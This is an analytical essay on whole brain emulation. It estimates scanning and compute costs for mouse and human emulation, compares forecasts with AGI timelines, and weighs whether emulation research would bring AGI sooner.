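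Forecasting sites mostly ask about earlier milestones. Metaculus' *Will a exascale volume of connectome be mapped and revealed* (2021) asks whether a map of that size will be public by June 2031. "Exascale" presumably means about an exabyte of images, twice what imaging a mouse brain at 10-nanometre resolution would produce. The question's 27 forecasters put the chance at 58%.

| Source | Date | What counts as success | Kind of estimate |
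|---|---|---|---|
| Wright, on Eon | About 2028 | Simulating a whole mouse connectome | Company goal |
| Allen Institute | About 2029–2034 | Full emulation of a fly or larval zebrafish | Researchers' estimate |
| Metaculus | 33% chance before 2030 | A worm upload that satisfies top computational neuroscientists | Crowd forecast |
| Metaculus | 58% chance by June 2031 | A public exascale connectome | Crowd forecast |
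| Schons, mouse | 2030s, perhaps ten years later | A convincing generic mouse | Conditional and optimistic |
| Schons, human | Late 2040s, perhaps 20–50 years later | A generic human | Conditional and optimistic |
| Metaculus | Median 2063 | A digital worm with the full range of behaviour, at least 90% accurate | Ten forecasters |
| Sandberg | Median 2064 | Everything needed for a human emulation | Model built on guesses |
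| 2025 survey of 312 neuroscientists | Median about 2065 | A mouse emulation | Expert opinion |

The two worm forecasts show how much the definition matters. One group thinks an emulation that satisfies experts is fairly plausible before 2030, while another doesn't expect one that does everything a worm does until 2063. The gap of about 30 years between Schons and the surveyed neuroscientists is harder to attribute to definitions. Schons gives an optimistic date for a well-funded programme whose earlier stages succeed, whereas the neuroscientists presumably allowed for failures and limited funding. The 2030s are better read as the earliest plausible decade for a mouse emulation than as the most likely one.

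### Scanning a human brain

A human brain has about 2,400 times the volume of a mouse's. It contains 86 billion neurons and, by djbinder's count, 170 trillion synapses. The AI model Claude wrote most of the appendices behind djbinder's cost estimates, so the main steps are worth recalculating.

Scanning time grows with brain volume, so one fast electron microscope that would need 80 years to scan a mouse brain would need about 190,000 years for a human brain. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that such a microscope costs $0.5–10 million, plus about the same for maintenance over three to five years. If each microscope lasts four years, the human scan would need about 48,000 of them and cost between $48 billion and $950 billion. djbinder's figure of roughly $100 billion is near the bottom of that range.

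Expansion microscopy could be much cheaper. At LICONN's speed, one microscope would take about 900,000 years to image a human brain. A newer type of microscope records 56 times as many voxels a second, which would reduce this to 16,000 years, but it can't yet resolve enough detail for tracing. If engineers solve that problem, 16,000 of these microscopes could image the brain in a year. At $175,000–250,000 each, they would cost $2.8–4 billion. The laboratory work would also need 900–1,500 full-time staff, or robots that do the same job.

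The appendices contain two easily corrected errors. First, they give the width of an expanded block of tissue as 16 centimetres, but a 1-millimetre block expanded 16-fold is only 1.6 centimetres across. The gel being processed at any time would therefore fill about 27 litres, not the 25–30 cubic metres djbinder gives. Second, they allow 6.5 hours to image each block, but LICONN took that long to image a thousandth of that volume. Even with the faster optics, a block would take almost five days. Neither correction changes the cost much, because the total of 16,000 microscope-years already reflects the slower rate.

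The scan could still be useless if tracing its neurons takes too much human work. In a sample of human cortex, experts spent about 3.5 hours correcting the tracing of each neuron. At that rate, a human brain's 86 billion neurons would take 300 billion hours. If software cut that 80-fold, as reported for Google's PATHFINDER, almost two million person-years of work would remain. A human connectome therefore requires tracing software that needs practically no human help, whereas a mouse project might be feasible with some.

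### Running a human emulation

djbinder's estimate of 10,000–40,000 H100s starts from the more detailed of two models that Zanichelli and colleagues analysed, with five compartments per neuron and short-term changes at the synapses. If the program updates everything every 0.1 milliseconds, the operations per second are

170 × 10¹² synapses × 80,000 + 86 × 10⁹ neurons × 3.45 million ≈ 1.4 × 10¹⁹.

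An H100 can do about 67 trillion operations a second on this kind of work, so the arithmetic alone would need about 207,000 chips. Updating a synapse only when a spike arrives saves nearly all of the synaptic work. At one spike a second and 100 operations per spike, the synapses need only 1.7 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, and the total falls to 3.2 × 10¹⁷ operations a second. Using less precise numbers doubles the chips' speed, so about 2,400 chips could do this at full efficiency.

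The synapses now account for about 5% of the arithmetic, down from 98%. This drop is not reflected in one appendix's argument that simpler neuron models would save almost nothing.

Memory, however, determines how many chips the emulation needs. At 16 bytes per synapse, the model fills 2.7 petabytes. Long-term plasticity roughly doubles this, and less precise numbers bring it back down to about 3.5 petabytes. Since an H100 holds 80 gigabytes, the emulation needs about 44,000 of them. djbinder reaches the lower figures by deleting the weakest synapses:

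| Assumption | Memory | H100s | Cost per hour at $2 a chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 70% of synapses deleted | 1 petabyte | 12,500 | $25,000 |
| About 40% deleted | 2 petabytes | 25,000 | $50,000 |
| None deleted | 3.5 petabytes | 44,000 | $88,000 |
| None deleted, plasticity stored at full precision | 4.5 petabytes | 56,000 | $112,000 |
| None deleted, 6,000 synapses per neuron | 10.6 petabytes | 133,000 | $266,000 |

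Nobody has validated deleting weak synapses in a detailed brain model, as djbinder acknowledges. It is especially risky for an upload, because some of those synapses may store things the person has learned. The last row reflects a disagreement about how many synapses the brain has. A total of 170 trillion means about 2,000 per neuron, but Schons's essay implies 3,000–6,000. Newer chips reduce the number of chips needed. With 288 gigabytes each, about 12,000 could hold the 3.5-petabyte model.

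djbinder thinks an emulation could run up to five times faster than a person. With 20,000 chips, each handles 4.3 million neurons and needs at least 11 microseconds to advance them by one step of 0.1 milliseconds. Five times real time allows 20 microseconds per step, including communication between the chips. But the 11 microseconds assume that the chips work at their peak speed. If they managed only 2% of it, about what the mouse cortex simulation achieved on Fugaku, each step would take 570 microseconds and the emulation would run at less than a fifth of real time. In 2024 researchers at Fudan University ran 86 billion much simpler neurons on 14,000 graphics chips at 1/120 of real time. Human speed is therefore a reasonable target for good engineering, but nobody has come close to it.

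By djbinder's central estimate, an emulated expert running at human speed would cost $40,000 an hour, 200 times as much as a living expert paid $200 an hour. The same chips could run 1,250–2,500 copies of a leading AI model. The first human emulation might therefore be as intelligent as a person and still have little effect on the economy.

### How the required fidelity changes the work

In the easiest case, a brain's wiring and cell types are enough to emulate it. Researchers could image the brain once without labelling any proteins, assign each neuron the properties of its type, and keep the synaptic weights fixed. Most of the money would go on imaging and tracing, and researchers could apply better neuron models to the same scan later. Testing would be quick because an emulation with fixed weights only has to behave correctly for seconds or minutes, but a human emulation of this kind could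 not learn a job.

If the emulation also needs molecular labels and neurons with compartments, researchers must find out which molecules matter before they scan a mouse brain, because scanning uses up the tissue. They therefore have to study flies and fish first, and a mouse map made too early might need repeating.

The scan would also take more microscope time. Microscopists can distinguish four to six proteins in one round of staining and have reached about 20 over several rounds. Twenty proteins would take four or five rounds, raising the human scan from 16,000 microscope-years to 64,000–80,000. Schons worries that accurate models might need hundreds of labels. The emulation could also need more computing power. With 500 compartments per neuron instead of five, the neurons alone would occupy about 230,000 H100s at peak speed, and arithmetic would again be a tighter limit than memory.

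The hardest case also requires measured rules for how synapses change. Karl Friston, a neuroscientist at University College London, told Wright that the human connectome is too complex ever to simulate fully because experience keeps changing its synapses. These changes don't rule out an emulation, but one meant to last would have to reproduce them. To work out the rules, researchers would need many measurements of how a neuron of a known type, in a known state, responds to a given input over minutes or days.

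One way to collect these measurements is to grow neurons in dishes, stimulate them, and preserve them at a chosen moment to see what has changed. djbinder estimates that each measurement would cost $30–100, so a million would cost $30–100 million and a hundred million would cost $3–10 billion. Preserving a neuron kills it, so each one can be measured at only one moment.

A million measurements may be too few, because the rule for a synapse may depend on the types of both neurons it connects. The human brain has 100–1,000 types of neuron, so a million measurements would give between 100 for each pairing, with 100 types, and only one, with 1,000 types. Neurons in a dish may also learn differently from neurons in a brain.

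Detailed simulations of the molecules in a synapse could replace some of these experiments, but they would cost far more. djbinder estimates $20,000 to $2 million per measurement if programmers adapted the software to graphics chips, which nobody has done yet, and 10–100 times as much with current methods. With either method, researchers would pay most of the cost only once, because people differ mainly in their wiring and share most of their learning rules. The work could be done during the scanning, but there would be a delay at the end while researchers watch an emulation learn for weeks or months to see whether it stays healthy.

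### When AGI might arrive

Forecasters disagree even more about AGI, partly because they define it differently. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reviews the forecasts. The report, written for the research organisation RAND, defines AGI as AI that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level in many fields.

The longest timelines they cite come from a large survey of AI researchers by Grace and colleagues, conducted in 2023 and published in 2025. The median answer was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour, which also depends on whether employers adopt the machines. In 2022, the median answers were 2060 and 2164. The wording of a question can move the date by ten to fifteen years.

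| Forecast | AGI date | What counts |
|---|---|---|
| Some leaders of frontier AI companies | About 2027–2030 | Their own definitions |
| Metaculus forecasters, 2025 | About 2030 | Fixed tests for "weak" and "strong" AGI, some including robotics |
| Prediction markets and models based on computing trends | 2030s | Varies |
| djbinder | Probably 2031–2036, otherwise by 2046 | No precise definition |
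| Grace and colleagues' survey | 2047 | Machines outperform people at every task |
| The same survey | 2116 | Full automation of labour |

Sarma and colleagues report all of these figures except djbinder's. They find that almost every method now gives earlier dates than it used to, but warn that the field has no resolved forecasts to show which methods work. AI has advanced a great deal since the 2023 survey, which is a reason to give its dates less weight. The company leaders know their own systems best, but they benefit when investors expect AGI soon.

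A human emulation might not meet these definitions. A copy of an ordinary person would perform like that person, so it would not outperform people at every task. At $40,000 an hour, it would also cost too much to compete for most economically valuable work. The first emulation to count as AGI might have to copy an exceptional person or run much more cheaply.

### When emulation could come first

A mouse emulation could well arrive before AGI. If Schons is right about the 2030s and AGI takes until the 2040s, there would be time to build a generic mouse emulation, and perhaps an upload that remembers a maze the original mouse learned. But a mouse emulation can't do human work, so this would not make emulation the first route to AGI.

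A human emulation would come first only if AGI arrived late and emulation went well. If AGI arrives in the 2030s, even Schons's optimistic date for a human emulation is at least eight or nine years too late. If AGI arrives around 2047, the two dates are close, but only if small-animal emulation succeeds soon, tens of billions of dollars become available, and the human brain needs no more detail than he expects. Emulation has a comfortable margin only if AGI takes until the second half of the century, or if the standard for AGI is full automation.

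Spending on the scale of AI investment might make a human emulation possible sooner. djbinder accepts that hundreds of billions of dollars would make a real difference but doubts that anyone will spend them before AGI. The money also couldn't speed up the work much at first, because the field is so small and new laboratories take years to build.

The two dates are also linked, because emulation needs AI to trace neurons, so a general slowdown in AI would delay both. The best case for emulation is that specialised tracing software keeps improving while general AI stalls, either because current methods reach a limit or because governments stop further development. djbinder estimates about a 1% chance that emulations are useful for safety and countries agree on such a halt. He multiplied two rough guesses of 10%, so the estimate is more an expression of his scepticism than a measured probability.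 Still, on the forecasts for the 2030s, AGI is much more likely to come first.

### How AGI could speed up emulation

AGI could remove much of the work that makes emulation slow today. It could trace neurons without human help, design experiments and write faster simulations. Some steps would still take time because cells have to grow and chemicals have to soak into tissue. djbinder estimates what would remain if a very capable AI were available tomorrow:

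| Step | Time | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Find and check the update rules | 3–12 months | Each batch of cultured neurons takes 1–3 months to mature, and at least two batches are needed |
| Scan a mouse, emulate it and test it | 2–4 months | Each attempt takes weeks to months |
| Scan a human brain | 2–4 months | Preparing the tissue takes weeks, and imaging depends on the number of microscopes |
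| All three in sequence | 7–20 months | |

djbinder puts the total at about six months at best and more than a year more realistically. The rows add up to at least seven months, so the shorter figure requires some of the steps to overlap. It also requires everything to work the first time. If two mouse emulations failed and each new attempt took two months, the total would grow by four months. A careful team might want to try monkeys before a person, which would add more.

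At the faster imaging rate, scanning a mouse brain needs less than seven microscope-years, so 80 microscopes could finish in a month. Scanning a human brain in three months would take about 64,000 microscopes, or about 256,000 if the emulation also needed four rounds of staining. Manufacturers now make a few hundred comparable microscopes a year. Parts for the 64,000 microscopes would cost $3–6 billion, and factories would have to start building them long before the mouse tests were finished. djbinder's schedule allows no separate time for manufacturing, so it depends on someone ordering the microscopes early.

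An AI might find a better way to scan brains, though djbinder doubts it, because any method has to extract petabytes of information about one particular brain from structures about 15 nanometres across. No known method can do this in a living brain without damaging it. X-rays can image preserved tissue without slicing it, at a resolution better than 40 nanometres, but only in pieces tens of micrometres wide. At present speeds, scanning a human brain would take millions of years. These limits are good evidence that a faster method would be hard to invent, but weaker evidence about what a system much more capable than today's scientists could do.

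Schons is more doubtful about how much AI can help, because the work has dozens of interdependent steps and much of it relies on skills that take years to learn in the laboratory. Even if AI sped up half of the steps a hundredfold, the other half would take as long as before. His argument concerns AI progress in general, while djbinder assumes superintelligence and nearly unlimited money, so both could be right. The first AGI systems might shorten the work by years without reducing it to months.

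djbinder thinks work done before AGI would save little of the time remaining after it. He guesses that if AGI were five years away, everything the field achieved by then would shorten the schedule after AGI by about a month, and an extra $100 million would account for roughly nine days of that. Nobody has seen such a situation, and a programme that identified the right molecules to label might save much more time by preventing a failed scan.

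Testing may be the slowest step. An AI could check within hours whether an emulated mouse runs to the water, but researchers would need to follow an emulated person through weeks or months of simulated time to check whether it still learns, sleeps and forms habits as people do. Even at five times human speed, a simulated year would take about ten weeks to observe.

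## Whether work towards emulation would bring AGI sooner

Emulation researchers could affect the date of AGI even if they never finish an emulation. While trying to upload a mouse, they might discover how its brain learns a maze from about ten rewards, and AI companies might use the discovery to train better systems. Such a discovery would be spillover, meaning a result of emulation research that helps engineers build other kinds of AI.

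A successful upload could also change when people expect AGI without changing when it arrives. If a mouse upload ran on a cheap computer, forecasters might decide that intelligence needs less computing than they had thought, and expect AGI sooner. A mouse project that failed could still bring AGI forward by years.

### How partial success could help AI companies

An emulation can do a brain's work only when nearly all of it functions, but parts of it might be useful much earlier. In 2008 Sandberg and Bostrom counted these early uses as a benefit for AI. In a passage from the same year, reposted in *Whole Brain Emulation 2* (2014), they also included benefits for pattern recognition and brain-computer interfaces.

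People worried about the safety of AGI came to see this possibility as a danger. Salamon's *Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI?* describes an informal poll at the 2009 Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of AI, in which the vast majority of workshop participants thought emulation would allow a safer start to AGI. Participants in a workshop after the 2011 summit were more cautious. Salamon and Luke Muehlhauser wrote the workshop's report, which readers discussed in *What is the value of strategy vs. object-level progress*. The participants' best guess was that humanity should not accelerate emulation technology, because doing so would, if anything, bring superintelligent machines sooner and leave less time to make them safe. They had put the chance of a good outcome at only about 14% if AI designed from scratch came first. Salamon and Muehlhauser admitted that their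 way of collecting these opinions had many shortcomings.

The two views are compatible, because an emulation might be the safest kind of AGI to have first even if trying to build one mainly helps others build a different kind first.

*The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence* (Eth, 2017) summarises Nick Bostrom's argument in *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom fears that work on emulation would first lead to brain-inspired AGI, which he considers the most dangerous kind because it would be messier than AI designed from scratch, and so harder to align with human values, and would lack the compassion that a copied person might have. He therefore suggests that even someone who thinks emulation would be safer might be wiser to promote AI designed from scratch.

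Eth accepts the risk but thinks some tools would help emulation more than brain-inspired AI. Emulation requires less understanding of concepts than brain-inspired AI does, but more understanding of details and more computing power. Eth would therefore develop tiny probes that record inside living synapses, because he doubts anyone can build an emulation without them. But he also expects the probes to reveal how neural circuits work, which the builders of brain-inspired AI want to know.

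One forum writer, who considers emulation research harmful on balance, expects partial results to come first because progress will be gradual in many respects at once. Researchers will understand small brains before large ones, and electrical signals that last milliseconds before chemical changes that last days. Long before a team can copy a whole human brain, it will be able to copy a small piece of cortex, or to model one type of neuron accurately for hours. AI companies have the staff and computers to try each advance as soon as it appears. The writer thinks the worst result would be to solve between 5% and 95% of the problems of emulation, and that most projects that make any progress would end up in that range.

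Keeping the work secret until it was finished would avoid the problem, but the author doubts that such a large, long project could stay secret. Using machine learning to fill gaps in a scan would make the problem worse, because it would combine structure from a brain with ordinary AI training and show AI companies how to do the same.

The argument depends on whether a piece of a brain is useful by itself. One reader of the 2011 report doubted this because building an AI from simulated neurons might be about as hard as building one from transistors. Another replied that evolution has already adapted neurons for intelligence, and that the brain provides a working example of how to connect them. The second reader has a point about the example, but engineers can follow it only if they can tell which of the brain's features matter.

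### Mapping connections without learning how they form

AI companies might get little from some kinds of brain data. Byrnes (2023), in *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective*, divides the brain into parts that run large-scale learning algorithms, such as the cortex and striatum, and parts that do other jobs, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem. Those two regions help produce innate drives such as hunger and the wish for company. Byrnes hopes researchers will understand them long before they understand the cortex. If researchers understood the cortex first, engineers could build a brain-like AGI without knowing how to make it care about anyone.

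Byrnes supports connectomics because he thinks it favours the safer order. A map of the cortex mainly records what a brain has learned. In the trained mouse, it would show strong synapses onto the left-turn neurons, but not the rule that strengthened them when the mouse found water. Neuroscientists have also studied the cortex so heavily that he expects further maps to add little about how it learns. The hypothalamus and brainstem contain hundreds of specialised circuits, most of which nobody has traced in detail, so researchers would learn much more from mapping those regions.

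In *Mapping the Brain for Alignment*, Marblestone and Payne argue that existing brain maps leave out the deep structures most relevant to reward, self-control and social behaviour. They think mapping these circuits could help engineers design better reward functions, the scores used to train an AI towards a goal. If so, the research would make AI safer. It might also make AI more capable, since a company could use a better reward function to train an AI for any purpose.

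A brain map is different from a learning rule, but as an emulation project goes on, that difference does less to prevent it from bringing AGI sooner. Comparing ten or twenty mice that had learned different routes, with the relevant proteins labelled, would reveal something about how learning changes synapses. An upload that keeps learning also needs accurate update rules, so its builders would have to work out the rules that Byrnes hopes will stay unknown for longer. Byrnes expects that anyone who understands the brain well enough to emulate it could already build brain-like AGI, and that somebody would do so first. He favours making the maps early partly because an emulation could then follow sooner. His argument therefore supports mapping brains much more than it supports a full emulation programme.

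### Which field led

Better data about brains would probably speed up AI now if AI had taken most of its main ideas from neuroscience, but the history of four important methods gives only limited evidence that it did.

Convolutional networks, which recognise images, are the strongest example of neuroscience leading to an advance in AI. Around 1960 David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found neurons in the visual cortex of cats that respond to an edge at a particular angle in one small part of the scene, and others that respond to the same edge across a wider area. Kunihiko Fukushima copied this arrangement in an artificial network in 1980, and in 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues trained a similar network to read handwritten digits. However, a convolutional network uses the same weights at every position in the image, so an edge detector learned in one corner works everywhere, and real synapses have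 no obvious way to do this. Backpropagation, which LeCun's team used to adjust the weights, also came from mathematics and engineering.

Temporal-difference learning is a method for working out which situations lead to reward. A program gives each situation a value V and, after each step, calculates the error in its prediction:

δ = r + γ · V(next) − V(now),

where r is any reward received and γ, a number up to 1, reduces the value of rewards that lie further ahead. It then changes V(now) by a small fraction of δ. Suppose a program values the labyrinth's third junction at 0.4 and the fourth at 0.7, there is no water at either, and γ is 1. On moving from the third to the fourth, it finds δ = 0.3 and raises the value of the third. Over many runs, the value of the water spreads back to the entrance.

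Richard Sutton published the method in 1988, drawing on psychologists' behavioural studies of animal learning and on dynamic programming, a mathematical way of planning decisions. Nearly a decade later, Wolfram Schultz and colleagues reported that dopamine neurons in monkeys behave much like δ. The neurons fire when juice arrives unexpectedly, stop responding to the juice once a signal predicts it, and fall quiet if the predicted juice doesn't come. The AI method came first, and neuroscientists then used its theory to explain their recordings.

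Attention entered modern AI in 2014 as a solution to a problem in machine translation. Earlier programs compressed each sentence into a fixed-length list of numbers, which lost information when the sentence was long. Dzmitry Bahdanau and colleagues built a program that could use all the original words, weighting each one according to the word it was about to write. Psychologists had used the term "attention" for something loosely similar in people, but Bahdanau and his colleagues didn't need data from brains to develop the method.

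The transformer, the design behind today's large language models, followed in 2017. Its inventors at Google kept attention and removed the part of earlier networks that read a text one word at a time, so graphics chips could process all the words of a training text at once. This change had no obvious source in neuroscience, although neuroscientists have since compared transformers with the hippocampus.

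djbinder, whose estimates of the cost of a human emulation appeared earlier, classifies 20 major innovations in AI in this way. Neuroscience contributed strongly to two of them, the original idea of neural networks and convolutional networks. It contributed weakly to five, including temporal-difference learning and attention, and not at all to the rest. If a weak contribution counts as half a strong one, neuroscience gets about 22% of the credit for the whole list but only 8% for the innovations since 2011. None of those after 2014 has a link to neuroscience.

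A count like this gives every innovation equal weight, which probably understates what neuroscience did for AI in the past, since nearly everything later on the list is a way of building or training neural networks. The count may also be a poor guide to the future. According to the forum post, few ideas have indeed passed from brains to AI, but this is because researchers have emulated so little of any brain. No engineer has ever had a complete mouse connectome or a verified set of update rules, so we can't tell from the record what one would do with them.

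At present, much of the help between the two fields goes from AI to emulation. Jain and Lichtman (2026) expect AI to drive a large part of future progress in mapping brains and simulating their circuits. The tracing software that a mouse project needs already relies on AI.

### Putting a number on spillover

djbinder tries to estimate how much sooner AGI would arrive if someone spent an extra $100 million on emulation. Let f be the share of AI progress that comes from neuroscience, B the amount the world spends each year on the relevant neuroscience, S the extra money, and T the number of years until AGI. Neuroscience then accounts for f · T years' worth of progress, and the extra money is a fraction S / (B · T) of what neuroscientists spend over that time. The time saved is

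f · T · S / (B · T) = f · S / B.

djbinder sets f at 3% and S / B at 7%, which gives 0.21% of a year, or about 0.8 days.

djbinder's appendix labels this as 0.8 days for each year of remaining timeline, but that is right only if someone spends another $100 million every year. Because T cancels, a single $100 million saves about 0.8 days in total, whether AGI is five years away or twenty. Spending that much every year for ten years would save about eight days.

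Both inputs are guesses. The table shows the days saved by a single $100 million under other values:

| Neuroscience's share of AI progress | $100 million is 5% of a year's relevant spending | 7% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.2 days | 0.3 days | 0.4 days |
| 3% | 0.5 days | 0.8 days | 1.1 days |
| 10% | 1.8 days | 2.6 days | 3.7 days |
| 20% | 3.7 days | 5.1 days | 7.3 days |

The last row uses djbinder's generous figure for the whole history of AI. For the future, djbinder thinks the most likely value of f is zero, and chose 3% to allow for the chance that it is higher. One argument for a low value is that AI companies, which spend far more than neuroscientists do, would presumably be moving tens of billions of dollars into neuroscience if it were a bargain. This is weak evidence, because companies often neglect basic research whose results their competitors can also use. Some investors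 may also disagree. Flourish, a company mentioned in the forum post, is reportedly funded with $500 million, and a neuroscientist there speaks of discovering the brain's "core algorithm".

The figure for annual spending is also uncertain. djbinder puts spending on relevant neuroscience at $1–2 billion a year in this calculation but at $2–4 billion a few paragraphs earlier, and elsewhere cites $0.5 billion for all basic neuroscience. With f at 3%, using $4 billion reduces the saving to about 0.3 days, and using $0.5 billion raises it to 2.2 days.

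A more serious objection is that the formula treats a dollar spent on emulation as no more useful to AI than the average dollar spent on neuroscience. Although djbinder counts only the neuroscience that bears on how brains compute, an emulation project might be unusually productive even compared with that work. Its staff would have to turn their findings into working software, which AI engineers could adapt more easily than a journal article. If each dollar were ten times as useful to AI as the average, $100 million would save about eight days.

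#### A small chance of a large discovery

Progress may also come in jumps, for example if current AI methods stop improving and the missing idea is something the brain does. djbinder considers a 20% chance per decade that neuroscience discovers such an idea, worth five years of AI progress. That averages one year saved per decade, so f becomes 10% and the time saved by $100 million rises to 2.6 days.

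The average of 2.6 days is misleading, because the $100 million would almost certainly save no time but has a small chance of saving five years. It is 0.7% of a decade's spending, so its chance of paying for the discovery is 20% × 0.7%, or about 1 in 700.

The result is therefore very sensitive to how likely a particular project is to make the discovery:

| Chance that the project finds a method worth five years | Average time saved |
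|---|---|
| 1 in 2,400 | 0.8 days |
| 1 in 700 | 2.6 days |
| 1 in 100 | 18 days |
| 1 in 20 | 3 months |
| 1 in 10 | 6 months |

Nobody has good evidence for any row. A general programme of scanning and proofreading probably belongs near the top, and a project designed to extract the learning rules of the cortex belongs further down. If a mouse project has even a 1% chance of finding such a rule, its expected effect is over 20 times what djbinder's central estimate implies.

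A discovery from emulation research can bring AGI forward by at most the time left until AGI would otherwise arrive. If AGI arrives in the early 2030s, a map of the whole mouse brain finished later that decade would come too late, and only the project's early results could have sped it up. Emulation research could speed up AGI the most if AGI would otherwise take until the 2040s or later. In that case conventional AI has probably stalled, so a new idea from the brain would also be more valuable.

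djbinder's central figures imply that spending the $1 billion Schons allows for a mouse emulation would bring AGI about eight days sooner, or 26 days sooner counting the chance of a discovery. This assumes that $1 billion has ten times the effect of $100 million. Large projects usually return less per dollar, but one of this size might also reach results that smaller ones can't.

### Whether a simpler brain is easier to borrow from

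The amount of detail an emulation needs might affect spillover into AI as well as cost, though the reasoning is unreliable for both low and high detail. If simple neurons and a wiring diagram are enough, an emulation arrives earlier, and AI engineers might easily reuse its principles, because their own networks also consist of simple units with weighted connections. If an emulation needs detailed molecular chemistry, it arrives later, and the chemistry might be of little use outside a brain.

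If low fidelity were enough, emulation would be easier, but the team would still have to image and trace about 70 million neurons. Simple neuron models could also be enough for a frozen emulation but not for one that learns. An emulation would then pass the maze test early, while the update rules, which AI companies would value most, remained unknown.

The link between simple parts and reusable principles is even weaker, because a model can work without anyone understanding it. *Intelligence Explosion analysis draft #2* presents this as an advantage of emulation. A mouse model with 230 billion copied weights might run to the water even if its builders could not state one principle that would improve a language model. Shiu and colleagues' very simple fly model predicted how flies feed but did not provide a general method of learning.

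Engineers can sometimes reuse a structure that they don't understand, as Jin and colleagues did with the fly's wiring. An AI company could similarly take a piece of emulated cortex, connect it to a new task and train it, without knowing why it worked. Experiments would have to test whether this works better than a randomly wired network of the same size, and the hybrid of worm brain and fly body shows that training can make unsuitable wiring look useful. The piece would also have to compete on cost with artificial networks that engineers have designed for their chips.

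Complicated chemistry can carry out a simple rule. Dopamine neurons depend on many kinds of molecule, but the error they appear to signal can be written as a one-line equation. Someone emulating a particular mouse might need to model the chemistry to reproduce its habits, while an AI engineer needs only the equation. Byrnes argues that the brain's learning algorithms are probably fairly compact, because humans have only about 20,000 protein-coding genes, and these must specify the rest of the body as well as the brain.

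So the fidelity needed for copying and the simplicity of the underlying principles are separate questions, and the answers combine in four ways:

| What copying a brain requires | The main principles are simple to state | The principles are hard to find or don't exist |
|---|---|---|
| Simple neurons and wiring | Emulation is relatively early, and AI benefits along the way | Emulation is relatively early, and AI engineers can reuse pieces only by trial and error |
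| Molecular detail | AI engineers can use the principles long before anyone finishes an emulation | Emulation is late and spillover is small |

The lower left cell is the worst case for someone who hopes that emulation will arrive before other AGI. Researchers would find the useful principles while studying the chemistry, and an emulation would still be decades away.

### What a successful maze upload would show about AGI

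A mouse upload that passed the labyrinth test would show that the scan had captured a learned route and that the model was detailed enough to preserve it. It would also show that a computer of a certain size can run a mouse's brain well enough to use such a memory. Only the computer's size bears at all directly on AGI, and it is weaker evidence than it may seem.

Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020) gives the best-known estimate of the human brain's computing power. He wrote the report to help the funder Open Philanthropy forecast AI, and he consulted more than 30 experts and compared four methods. He concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to perform tasks as well as the human brain does, given the right software. One method adds up the operations needed to model learning and the signals between neurons in enough detail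 to reproduce what a person can do. It gave a range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

An emulation also gives only an upper bound on the computing power a task needs. If an emulated person can do the task on a certain computer, that computer is powerful enough, but a different program might need far less. For example, a program that simulates every transistor in a pocket calculator performs thousands of operations to add two numbers, though the computer running it could add them in one. Similarly, an emulation may spend most of its operations simulating processes that keep cells alive but contribute nothing to the answer.

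The mouse figures from earlier show how loose the bound could be. If each human neuron cost as much to simulate as a mouse neuron, the cheapest working mouse upload would imply the second row below:

| Estimate for a human brain | Operations per second | Multiple of Carlsmith's figure |
|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith, matching the brain's performance of tasks | 10¹⁵ | 1 |
| 86 billion neurons at 0.3 million operations each | 2.6 × 10¹⁶ | 26 |
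| djbinder, synapses updated only when spikes arrive | 3.2 × 10¹⁷ | 320 |
| 86 billion neurons at 4 million operations each | 3.4 × 10¹⁷ | 340 |
| djbinder, everything updated every 0.1 milliseconds | 1.4 × 10¹⁹ | 14,000 |

Even the upload that needed the least compute would thus be consistent with Carlsmith's estimate and give no reason to lower it. It would count somewhat against the part of his range above 2.6 × 10¹⁶, though human neurons have larger dendrites than mouse neurons and may take more compute to simulate. An upload that needed a lot of compute would give no reason to raise the estimate either, because someone might later find a program that did the same thing with less.

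A failed upload would be just as hard to interpret. If the uploaded mouse forgot its maze because the modellers had left out a protein, that would show that the protein matters for copying a mouse, but not that an AI needs anything like it.

The computing needed to run an upload also doesn't show how much is needed to train an AI, which is one of the main things a forecaster of AGI wants to know. The scan provides the weights that the mouse acquired during its life, built on circuits that evolution shaped. An AI company must find its own weights by training, which takes far more computing than answering one question afterwards. Carlsmith's estimate of 10¹⁵ operations a second has the same limit. At the speed used earlier for brain models, about 15 H100 chips can perform that many, so hardware of that power is already common, and if his estimate is right, the remaining task is to find the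 software.

A successful upload might still be indirect evidence that AGI is near, because both depend on progress in AI. Suppose a forecaster thinks AGI has a 50% chance of arriving by 2040, and that a mouse upload in the mid-2030s is 1.2 times as likely if AGI will arrive by 2040 as if it won't. A successful upload would then raise the forecaster's probability from 50% to about 55%. The forecaster could get most of that information sooner by watching how well AI traces neurons.

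Researchers could go beyond the standard maze test by putting the mouse's update rules into an artificial network that has never seen a maze and checking whether it too learns a six-turn route from about ten rewards. If it did, and then learned other things as quickly, they would have a general learning method that AI companies could use at once. That would bring AGI sooner and justify a larger change in when people expect it.

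### The evidence from AI itself

Present AI systems are much better evidence about when AGI will arrive than a mouse emulation would be. They already do some of the work that defines AGI, and researchers can test new versions every few months. Sarma and colleagues recommend tracking how long a task AI agents can complete alone and how much AI research they have taken over. They would revise longer timelines if agents could finish software projects of several weeks alone, or if AI did more than half of AI research. They also see predictive value in trends in computing power, in the amount of money investors put at risk, and in scaling laws, which describe how performance improves regularly as models and their training grow.

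Leading benchmarks often stop being informative within two years because the best systems score near the maximum. Some systems were also trained on the test questions. Researchers can still replace a bad benchmark with a better one, but no improvement to the maze test would make it measure language or engineering.

Existing AI systems also provide tighter upper bounds than emulation would on the computing a task needs. djbinder assumes that one copy of a leading AI model runs on 8 to 16 H100s, compared with about 20,000 for an emulated person. If so, 8 to 16 chips are enough for any task that such a model already does as well as a person. An emulated person would still provide an upper bound for tasks that no AI can do yet, but an emulated mouse wouldn't, because mice can't do those tasks either.
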